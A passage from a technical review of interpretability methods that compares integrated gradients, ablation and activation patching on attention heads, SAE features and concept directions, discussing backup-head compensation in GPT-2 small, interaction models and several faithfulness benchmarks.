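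The proof doesn't rule out IG. The output above is $q + b - qb$, the OR label, and IG with a zero baseline gives each component 1/2. A version of IG did poorly in their experiments, but it interpolated one layer at a time while the other layers ran normally, so it never switched off name movers in one layer together with backups in another.

In GPT-2 small, setting the three name movers to zero lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. To see what compensated, Gong and colleagues measured how much each head's output directly favoured the right name. When the name movers were removed, the combined contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. The contribution of the remaining 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39, so the documented backups account for only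 about half of the compensation. Part of the rest may come from the negative name movers, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of them, L10H7, begins to favour the right answer once the name movers are removed.

When the backups were frozen at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal, the model lost a further 0.57 logits. This is good evidence that their response reduces the loss caused by the removal.

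Gong and colleagues tested how well the method's ranking separated the eight documented backup heads from the other heads. It reached an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best intact-model attribution score. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that did about as much damage when removed as the name movers did. Using 16 of these as the primary set instead gave an average AUROC of about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads and not just on damaging the model.

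Only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups, so the ranking is less accurate at the top than its high AUROC suggests. The documented labels also came from a similar experiment, which favours the method. To address this, Gong and colleagues identified, without removing anything, five weak heads that resemble name movers, and the ranking found them with an AUROC of 0.983. But measuring which heads are active on the same prompts as the name movers recovered the documented backups almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.93. Candidates can therefore be found without removal, but removal tests whether they take over.

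Results beyond the name movers were positive but weaker. The method's scores agreed in direction with an independent measure of compensation in eleven of the twelve tests on four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

### From heads to concept directions

The split between denoising and interaction applies to a concept direction with the same algebra. If we patch coefficient $c_i$ between two inputs and keep everything else in the activation fixed, $\delta_m$ becomes $(c_i - c_i')\,v_i$ and $\delta_s$ becomes the rest of the difference between the two activations. The interaction vanishes under the same conditions. Inputs that differ mainly in one concept should therefore give similar noising and denoising scores for it.

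The interaction values for GPT-2 heads don't carry over to concept directions. A head writes a vector that can contain many concepts, so its interaction of −2.281 can't be assigned to any one of them. The pattern of dependence between heads also doesn't carry over to directions within a layer. Patching an early head changes what later heads compute, which is why the S-inhibition heads depend on the detectors. But changing one direction's coefficient doesn't change the others in the same activation, so directions at one layer can interact only through the read-out above them. Compensation is still possible there, because later layers may hold backups.

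Patching and ablation can disagree about a direction even when there is no interaction. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies an activation that contains several "carriers", each a fixed direction with a coefficient that depends on the input. The read-out is linear, and the sign of its output determines the decision. As with any affine read-out, patching a carrier changes the output in proportion to the difference between its coefficients on the source input and the input under study. Ablating the carrier to zero changes the output in proportion to its coefficient on the input under study, so the size of one change does not limit the size of the other.

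Khemais uses this to prove that there are inputs for which patching any one carrier flips the decision but ablating any one carrier does not. In an example with two carriers, the output is the sum of their coefficients, which are both −0.5 on the input under study and both 1 on the other input.

| Change to the first input | Coefficients | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 and −0.5 | −1 | Negative |
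| Patch either carrier | 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 | Positive |
| Ablate either carrier | 0 and −0.5 | −0.5 | Negative |

An analyst who only patched would conclude that each carrier controls the decision. One who only ablated would conclude that neither matters.

Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since several carriers protect the same decision. But it can occur without redundancy. With one carrier and an output of $c - 0.5$, the same coefficients give outputs of −1 on the first input and 0.5 on the other. The patch flips the first decision, while the ablation only raises the output to −0.5. Because the methods use different baselines, the patch moves the coefficient by 1.5 and the ablation moves it by 0.5. Counting flipped decisions makes this difference in size look like a contradiction.

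Real read-outs also contain interactions. Khemais ablates a carrier by editing the network's weights, and editing a head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, which the linear model ignores. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the linear model predicted an edit's effect less accurately when this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 edits). An apparent threshold between good and bad predictions in the first 14 edits disappeared in the other 25. The linear result is therefore an approximation that gradually becomes less accurate as interactions grow.

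### Pairwise models of SAE directions

The best direct evidence on concept directions comes from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token. They removed random subsets of these features, left the rest of the activation in place (including the part the SAE does not explain), and recorded the output. They then fitted two models to the results:

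$$\text{first-order: } \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i, \qquad \text{pairwise: } \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \theta_{ij}\, x_i x_j,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. With 16 features, the first-order model has 17 coefficients and the pairwise model has 137. Of the 384 subsets for each prompt, 256 served to fit the models and 128 to test them.

Ma and colleagues define the additivity residual as the share of the output's variance that the best first-order model cannot explain. For example, if each subset of features is equally likely, an AND of two features has a variance of $3/16$, of which the interaction contributes $1/16$, so the residual is one third. For XOR the residual is 1, because knowing one feature alone does not help predict the output.

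The sum of single-feature terms ranked unseen subsets well across 18 combinations of three language models and six tasks, including subject-verb agreement and the name task. Its average rank correlation with the real outputs was 0.978. Adding pairs improved the ranking in every combination and raised the average to 0.996. This gain is small, so the results give little reason to think that these outputs depend heavily on interactions.

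The choice of directions affected the result. Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions within the space they span, keeping their total the same, and repeated the test. The SAE's own directions had a lower residual in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the median residual was 0.022 for the SAE and 0.120 for the rotations. Rotating the directions doesn't change the network, so how strongly concepts interact depends partly on which directions we choose as concepts.

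Halving the amount removed lowered the residual and improved first-order rankings in eight of nine settings. The curvature formula predicts this, because halving two movements cuts their interaction to about a quarter but their separate effects only to about half, as long as the curvature stays similar.

Interactions were much larger in an experiment that added directions to the activation instead of removing existing ones. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for steering the behaviour of Llama-3.1 8B, added them to its activations in 1,024 combinations, and measured the response on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

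| Model of the combined effect | Rank correlation | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.587 | 64% |
| Pairwise | 0.779 | 39% |

Pairs matter a great deal here, and groups of three or more probably matter too, although some of the remaining 39% is fitting error. This was one test on one model, and the results varied between subject areas, so it doesn't establish how strongly steering directions interact in general.

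Ma and colleagues show that some sum of single-feature terms usually predicts the effect of joint removals, but ordinary ablation scores may not be the right terms to add. Each first-order coefficient $\theta_i$ is estimated from many subsets, so it reflects a feature's average effect across contexts, while an ablation score measures the effect only when every other feature is present. For an AND of two features, the best first-order model gives each a coefficient of 0.5, while ablating either one gives a score of 1.

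*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated SAE features in groups and measured the effects on features in a later layer. Removing two features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. The combined effect exceeded the sum in only 0.14% of the measurements.

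Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but backup heads produce the opposite effect. When one component can replace another, removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. We would expect a joint effect below the sum if the features depend on each other or if the later features stop responding to further damage. The shortfall was no smaller for the one triple that mixed features from different biological processes (0.56). This suggests a general levelling-off rather than a special relationship between similar features, but the evidence is tentative because there were only eight triples.

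### Whether groups must be tested

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that only a full search over groups is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that such a search is impossible for current models. The 26 circuit heads have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Testing only pairs is feasible for small sets, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but it misses effects that depend on three or more heads.

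They advise treating the interaction as information rather than as an error to remove. Running both noising and denoising on every head takes 290 runs per pair of prompts, including the two unpatched runs. A large gap between the two results means that a head's importance depends on context, but the test does not identify what the head depends on. A gap near zero can hide effects that cancel, as it does for L11H2.

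Conditional co-ablation takes fewer runs than testing pairs if the analyst already has a primary set to remove. For three name movers and 141 candidates, it takes 283 runs, not counting the intact run, whereas measuring every pair of a candidate and a name mover takes 567. It also captures the combined effect of all larger groups that link a candidate to the primary set. It needs fewer runs because it tests candidates against only one removal, so it would miss a backup for some other part of the circuit.

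Fitting a model to random subsets needs no primary set, and 256 runs were enough for 16 features. But the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of features. Fifty features need 1,276 coefficients and 200 need 20,101, and determining them takes at least as many runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest first clustering components by function, perhaps with automated agents, and then testing the clusters. This would have worked well for the name task, where the groups were distinct, but many behaviours may not divide into distinct groups.

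For most networks, researchers therefore have to choose a short list of components before testing any groups. Choosing it by single-ablation scores would exclude the dormant backups that group tests are meant to find, because they score zero. Including components with high denoising scores would help, because L9H9 ranks first by that measure. Including components that are active on the same inputs as one already known to matter would also help.

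Group tests are needed to support the claim that a model can do without a concept, or that a given list of components explains a behaviour. They are not needed to predict what one edit will do to one input, because running that edit gives the answer. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers reduces the margin by about a tenth, and an analyst who ran no further tests would conclude that the model barely uses them.

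## Tests of faithfulness and their results

Faithfulness is relative to a set of interventions, so the result of any test depends on which interventions the researcher chooses. Most tests are of three kinds.

A deletion test uses only the ranking of the concepts. The researcher removes the highest-scoring concept, then also the next, until none are left, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the concepts in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. The usual summary is the average output over all the steps.

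In a correlation test, researchers change one concept at a time and compare the measured effects with the concepts' importance scores. In a ground-truth test, they build a model or an input so that they know in advance which concepts matter, then check whether those concepts get high scores.

### How a test can favour one method

Take $f = 0.6c + ab$ again, with all three concepts present and a baseline of zero. Ablation and IG both score $c$ at 0.6, but ablation scores $a$ and $b$ at 1 each, while IG scores them at 0.5 each. Suppose we predict the effect of removing several concepts by adding up their scores.

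| Concepts removed | True drop in output | Ablation prediction | IG prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| All three | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

An ablation score always matches the measured effect of removing a single concept, because the test repeats the measurement that defines the score. The same is true of patching if the test inserts values from the same contrasting input. IG scores add up to the whole change in output, so their sum always matches the effect of removing everything at once. A test that uses only one of these kinds of removal is circular, because at least one method passes it by definition.

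When all seven removals are included, which method does better depends on how error is measured. Ablation is exactly right in five cases and IG in three, but their average absolute errors are equal, at about 0.29. The average squared error is 0.29 for ablation and 0.14 for IG, because IG makes more errors but smaller ones.

A deletion test gives a different result again. Deleting in IG's order, which starts with $c$, takes the output from 1.6 to 1, 0 and 0. Deleting in ablation's order, which starts with $a$ and then $b$, takes it to 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The first deletion in ablation's order lowers the output more, but IG's order gives a lower average output. The best order is $a$, $c$, $b$, which gives 0.6, 0 and 0, and neither set of scores produces it. Finding it requires recomputing the ablation scores after each deletion, since $b$ no longer matters once $a$ is gone.

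To avoid circularity, a test needs interventions that none of the methods used to compute their scores. Removing random subsets, as Ma and colleagues did with SAE features, would test all three methods fairly. Dhawan's fly-vision experiment measured single replacements, so ablation would have scored perfectly by construction. MIB patches many connections at once, and exact single patching did surprisingly badly on it.

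### SAE features in GPT-2

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested scores for SAE features in GPT-2 small, using an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7 and SST-2, a set of one-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative. It compared IG with SHAP and with a less compute-intensive score that multiplies the slope at the actual activation by the feature's distance from the baseline.

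These scores explain the output of a probe, not of GPT-2 itself. The probe is a separate classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained to predict a review's sentiment from the SAE features at its last token. The interventions change a feature inside GPT-2 and measure the margin between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful". A feature that correlates with positive reviews could help the probe even if GPT-2's later layers never use it for that margin. An IG score that correctly measured the feature's importance to the probe would then be a poor measure of its importance to GPT-2.

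Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this set-up to find out whether the features matter to the language model. But with this set-up, a weak correlation could come from a bad attribution method or from a probe that relies on different features than GPT-2 does. Applying integrated gradients directly to GPT-2's margin would distinguish between these explanations.

A linear probe on all the features classified 76.1% of validation reviews correctly. A second probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, classified 73.5% correctly. It was trained on 116 features that were active in at least 5% of reviews and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe. All three attribution methods give identical scores for the linear probe, so only the neural probe is useful for measuring their agreement. For the neural probe, the rank correlation was 0.80 between IG and the slope-based score, 0.62 between IG and SHAP,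 and 0.42 between SHAP and the slope-based score.

Agreement with the interventions was weaker. The table compares each feature's score, averaged over 2,000 reviews, with the effect of increasing that feature at the last token. "Importance" compares only the sizes of these values, while "direction" keeps their signs.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
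| Neural | IG | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural | Slope-based | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Linear | All three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight alone | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The importance correlations for IG and SHAP were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but none remained significant when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random samples of 20 features and corrected across all of them. They conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that any of them is faithful. This is right, and would be even if the correlations had been higher, because IG and the slope-based score use the same gradients and baseline and can share errors.

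The poor results for direction are less informative than they look. For the linear probe, the score of feature $j$ on one review is $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ is the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 training reviews. Averaging over 2,000 other reviews gives

$$w_j(\bar x_j - \mu_j).$$

Both averages estimate the same number because both samples come from the same dataset. Their difference is mostly sampling noise, so its sign is close to random. A mean baseline always causes this cancellation over a dataset. The cancellation probably explains why the weight alone predicts the direction of the effect fairly well, while the weight multiplied by this difference doesn't. It is less exact for the neural probe, but the same problem is likely to occur there.

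Scores for individual reviews avoid the problem. On 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features and compared the effects with SHAP scores for that review and with the averaged scores. The individual scores seemed far better when inactive features were included, because many features with high average scores were inactive in any given review, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect. Among active features, the averaged scores for the neural probe predicted importance better (0.371 against 0.077), while the individual scores predicted the direction of the effect better (0.094 against −0.438). Most of the gap in direction comes from the negative correlation for the averaged scores. These scores use the same signs for every review, so they repeat any chance error 100 times.

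The correlation of about 0.28 is also for increasing a feature. The ablation comparison covered only 20 features and gave correlations of 0.194 for SHAP and 0.114 for IG, neither distinguishable from zero. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well IG predicts the effect of ablation.

### Inserted and deleted sentiment

To find out whether the weak correlations were due to the scores or the test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences by deleting the only sentiment word from a review, and 100 more by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral review. GPT-2's margin moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. They then counted a feature as relevant if its activation changed between the two sentences in a pair, and tested whether the scores separated relevant features from randomly chosen ones.

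SHAP scores for the individual sentence reached an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520, barely above chance, for deletions. Averaged scores, which the study reports together for SHAP, IG and the slope-based method, reached 0.792 for insertions and 0.509 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that attribution detects the presence of a feature's influence better than its absence, perhaps because a deletion changes many features slightly.

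The averaged scores are the same for every sentence, yet they did exactly as well on insertions as scores computed for each sentence. A fixed ranking of the features is therefore enough to reach 0.792, so the test may mainly reward high scores for features that change often. Insertions and deletions also affect different parts of the sentence. An added clause changes the end, where the study reads the activations, whereas a deletion usually changes an earlier word.

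The deletion result may also follow from the formula. The study compares ablation effects with scores for the edited sentence. If it also used those scores for deletions, a feature that the deleted word had activated would often have zero activation, and its score would be $w_j(0 - \mu_j)$. This is usually small, because most SAE features are rarely active and so have a small average activation $\mu_j$. Using the original sentence as the baseline would give these features large scores, but Xie and Al-Moubayed rejected it because the scores would then be proportional to the change in activation that defines a relevant feature, which would make the test circular.

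### Whether film reviews are too simple

SST-2 is useful for testing how attribution methods handle interactions only if sentiment in its reviews depends on more than individual words. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked this in 10,103 reviews. For the 20 features with the highest SHAP scores, the average correlation between a feature's activation and the presence of a listed sentiment word was only 0.063 in absolute value. A classifier that saw only the listed words was 62.9% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the linear probe on SAE features. About 23 of the 116 selected features were active in a typical review.

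This is reasonable evidence that the SAE features do more than detect sentiment words, but the results neither show nor require interactions between them. The linear probe, which adds up one term per feature and has no interactions, was slightly more accurate than the neural probe, which can represent them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the neural probe had far fewer features. Earlier layers may already have combined "not" and "good" into a single feature by layer 7, and an additive probe could then handle negation.

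A direct check would be to fit the label using the same features with and without their pairwise products, and compare the errors. If the products didn't reduce the error, SST-2 would be a poor dataset for comparing IG with ablation, since the two methods differ little when the label is additive in the features.

### When the score and the intervention share a target

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested IG without a separate probe. They gave language models descriptions of personal conflicts, sometimes with a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They trained a small module that adds a vector to the residual stream at each token, so that the model's word predictions match those it would make with the suggestion added or removed. IG starts from a baseline with no added vectors and divides the improvement in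 this match among the vectors. The ablation sets one vector to zero and measures the match again.

The median rank correlation between IG scores and ablation effects was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Using only the length of the added vector as the score gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so IG adds useful information beyond length. The IG correlations are much higher than those for the SAE features, as we would expect when the score and the intervention concern the same output and share a baseline.

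These correlations are still an optimistic estimate. Each covers ten vectors, five with the largest IG scores and five chosen at random, and such a mix is easier to rank than ten vectors with similar scores. The vectors are also edits at particular tokens, not concept directions, so the result applies to concepts only by analogy.

### Deletion and insertion in vision models

Visser and colleagues tested their contrastive scores by deletion in a ResNet-50. For each of 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, they removed two concepts and measured how far the margin between the classes moved in the predicted direction. The margin moved further when they chose concepts by the contrastive ranking than when they used a random ranking or a ranking by importance to the target class alone. The advantage over the target-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the other class.

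The class-wise ranking is a weak baseline, because a concept that many hounds share can be important for "beagle" but have little effect on the margin between beagle and English foxhound. Visser and colleagues saw this when they split each concept's score into its effects on the two logits. Several important concepts had large effects on both logits, and these partly cancelled in the margin. When they compared beagle with Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses less often, more of the concepts raised the beagle logit while hardly affecting the ridgeback logit.

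The experiment can't show whether IG is better than ablation, because the concepts come from the layer just before the final affine layer, where ablating each coefficient to zero would give the same scores as IG. But the deletions remove projections from the original activation, so they are a useful check that the ranking holds despite the imperfect reconstruction.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, measured how concepts in one layer of a ResNet-50 contribute to a concept in a later layer, with non-linear layers in between, so the choice of attribution method can make a difference. They set the coefficients of the earlier concepts to zero in ranked order (deletion), or restored them in that order (insertion), and measured how closely the later activation matched the direction of the target concept. Over 100 images, IG gave the fastest fall in this match under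 deletion and the fastest rise under insertion of the attribution methods compared, which included DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input.

During insertion, the match sometimes rose above its value with all the concepts present, because a signed ranking adds the helpful concepts first and the harmful ones last. This rise shows that integrated gradients gets many of the signs right, which a ranking by absolute size would not reveal.

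The test suits IG because IG and the deletions both use zero as the baseline and change many concepts together. Kim and colleagues didn't include single ablation or patching, so we don't know how either would have done. They also started from activations rebuilt out of concepts, which only roughly match the originals. In the three tested layers for which they report the error, the part left out was between 51% and 69% as long as the original activation. The curves therefore apply to the rebuilt activations and may not hold for the real ones.

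### Random explanations as a control

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may produce unnatural activations. The same objections apply to ablation as a score, so a deletion test can't independently show that ablation is sound.

The alternative is a surrogate, a simple calculation meant to reproduce the model's output from the explanation. A more faithful explanation should bring the surrogate's output closer to the model's. Kumar and Ahuja checked two earlier surrogates and their own, called SURF, by giving them three explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The best explanation used the final layer's weights as the concept directions and importances. The second replaced the importances with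 random numbers, and the third replaced the directions as well. The table gives the share of images for which each surrogate predicted the same class as the model.

| Surrogate | Model's own weights | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE-Eval | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

C-SHAP-Eval scores random concepts far higher than the model's own weights. It trains an extra network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation, so a good score can reflect what that network has learned rather than the quality of the explanation. A version with a different training objective stays near 6% in all three cases. ICE-Eval detects random directions, but it doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect errors in them. It therefore can't be used to compare IG with ablation, since both are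 methods for computing those importances.

SURF multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance, adds up the results for each class, and compares the totals for all classes with the model's output. With random importances, the highest total still usually belongs to the right class, but the resulting probabilities are badly wrong. Their total variation distance from the model's probabilities rises from 0 to 0.862. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

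SURF is guaranteed to give a perfect result for the model's own weights, because its calculation is then the same as the model's final layer. Its response to random explanations is better evidence that it measures something useful. When Kumar and Ahuja applied it to seven published methods with five concepts per class, none came close to reproducing the model. The best, an SAE, had a probability error of 0.195. ICE chose the right class for 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628, so matching the top class is too easy a test.

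SURF works only at the final layer, where the three methods' scores can differ only through the baseline or the way the concepts are measured, so it can't separate the methods. Even a version for earlier layers would test only whether contributions add up to the output, not whether removing a concept has the predicted effect. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) designed an image classifier in which concept contributions from any layer add up exactly to each logit. They report that these contributions do better than approximate importance measures, but an exact sum doesn't guarantee that removing a concept changes the logit by exactly its contribution.

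Their network uses units that multiply the usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the input and the weights. Suppose a unit has weights $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, multiplies the sum by the cosine itself, and receives the input $(1, 1)$. The cosine is 1 and the output is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, with each coordinate contributing 0.71. If one coordinate is set to zero, the weighted sum and the cosine both fall to 0.71, so the output is 0.5. The output drops by 0.91, which is more than the removed coordinate's contribution of 0.71, because the lower cosine also reduces the other coordinate's contribution.

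### LIBERTy and interventions on text

For *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) specified which concepts influence which others, then had GPT-4o generate medical posts, job applications and interviews with nurses from the resulting concept values. To change one concept, they gave it a new value, updated everything that depends on it, and generated the text again with the same writing template, author details and random values. The difference between the studied model's predictions on the two versions is the true effect of the change.

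The benchmark measures order-faithfulness, which is how often an explanation correctly predicts which of two concept changes to the same text raises the probability of each class more. Guessing would score about 0.5. LEACE, a method related to direction ablation, erases everything in the hidden representation that allows a linear classifier to detect a concept. It scored 0.46 on the medical posts. The best method finds other generated texts that already have the new concept value, chooses those that are otherwise most similar, and compares the model's predictions for them. It scored 0.75, though its average includes GPT-4o, on which LEACE can't run.

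The result is evidence against using erasure to predict how a model would respond to a different text, but not against using it to measure which internal information the model's output depends on. The benchmark changes a symptom in the text, and that change passes through the whole network, while erasure removes the symptom's linear traces from the representation. Overlap between concepts probably also contributes to the result. The disease determines the symptoms in this dataset, so symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together. Erasing whatever predicts light sensitivity could therefore remove part of the signal for headache, even when the rewritten text still mentions the headache.

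In one published example, LEACE did better at ranking symptoms over the whole dataset. Its top three symptoms for a fine-tuned model included two of the three most influential ones. Toker and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients or activation patching.

A model may not follow the rule that generated the data. In the nurse interviews, where the task is to predict the risk of workplace violence, changing a nurse's age shifts the outcome under that rule by 1.154 on average (the sum of the absolute changes across the possible outcomes). The same change shifted the predictions of a fine-tuned DeBERTa model by only 0.758. An attribution method that recovered the rule perfectly would therefore overstate how much this model uses age. Toker and colleagues avoid this error by comparing explanations with the model's measured response, not with the rule.

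### WOMBAT and networks built by hand

Researchers can know the rule a model follows by setting its weights by hand. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) did this in *WOMBAT* for 14 networks, each detecting a particular group of atoms in a molecule. The networks use AND to check that all the parts of the group are present, and OR to check whether the group occurs anywhere in the molecule. Each network classified millions of real molecules without an error. A good attribution should rank every atom in the group above every other atom.

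IG came closest to doing this consistently, provided that the networks computed OR with products. The plain gradient failed on those networks because their output saturates. When networks took a maximum instead, gradients reached only one copy of the group in molecules with several.

For one of the groups, however, IG ranked the atoms imperfectly in about 15% of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced a similar error in another network, where IG gave a carbon atom outside the group more credit than some atoms inside it. Fading in only the carbon from zero, with the other atoms at their real values, never changed the final output. But IG fades in all the atoms together, and near the point where the network detects the group, the carbon temporarily strengthens the network's internal activations. IG counts this as a contribution.

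The simplest version of the error needs only two features. Let

$$g = \min\big(1,\ a(1 + b)\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. The output equals $a$ in all four cases, so $b$ is irrelevant, and both ablation and denoising give it zero. On the path where both equal $t$, the output is $t + t^2$ until it reaches 1 at $t \approx 0.618$. The slope with respect to $b$ is $t$ up to that point and zero afterwards, so IG gives $b$ a score of $0.618^2/2 \approx 0.19$ and $a$ the other 0.81. The scores still add up to 1, and computing the integral more accurately wouldn't help.

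Matuszek and colleagues also built two networks that make the same prediction for every real molecule but get very different IG scores. One does redundant calculations on neighbouring atoms, and IG spreads the attribution over those atoms. The networks differ on the artificial inputs between zero and a real molecule, so this doesn't violate the axiom that identical functions must get identical scores.

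The ground truth also suits some methods better than others. If a molecule contains two separate copies of the group, the benchmark counts the atoms in both as important. Removing any one atom leaves the other copy intact, so ablation would score every atom zero and fail the benchmark, even though it correctly measures the effect of each removal. If there is only one copy, ablation would rank the atoms perfectly. The researchers warn against using the benchmark to decide which method is best, and recommend it for studying individual failures.

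### Planted interactions between concept directions

None of these studies evaluates all three of IG, direction ablation and activation patching on concept directions with planted interactions. For labels that depend heavily on interactions, the comparison therefore relies on calculations such as those for $f = 0.6c + ab$ and on evidence from related cases, such as attention heads, atoms and probe features.

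The missing experiment would be practical in a small network. Researchers could plant known directions, build labels from them using AND, OR and XOR, and compute all the scores from the same baseline. They could then test how well the scores predict the effect of removing pairs and larger groups of directions that no method had used to compute its scores. They would need to report results separately for each kind of label, because the mix of labels can determine which method scores best. With both concepts present and a baseline of zero, IG misses XOR, ablation misses OR and denoising misses AND, so a benchmark with equal numbers of the three labels would give every method a detection rate of two thirds.
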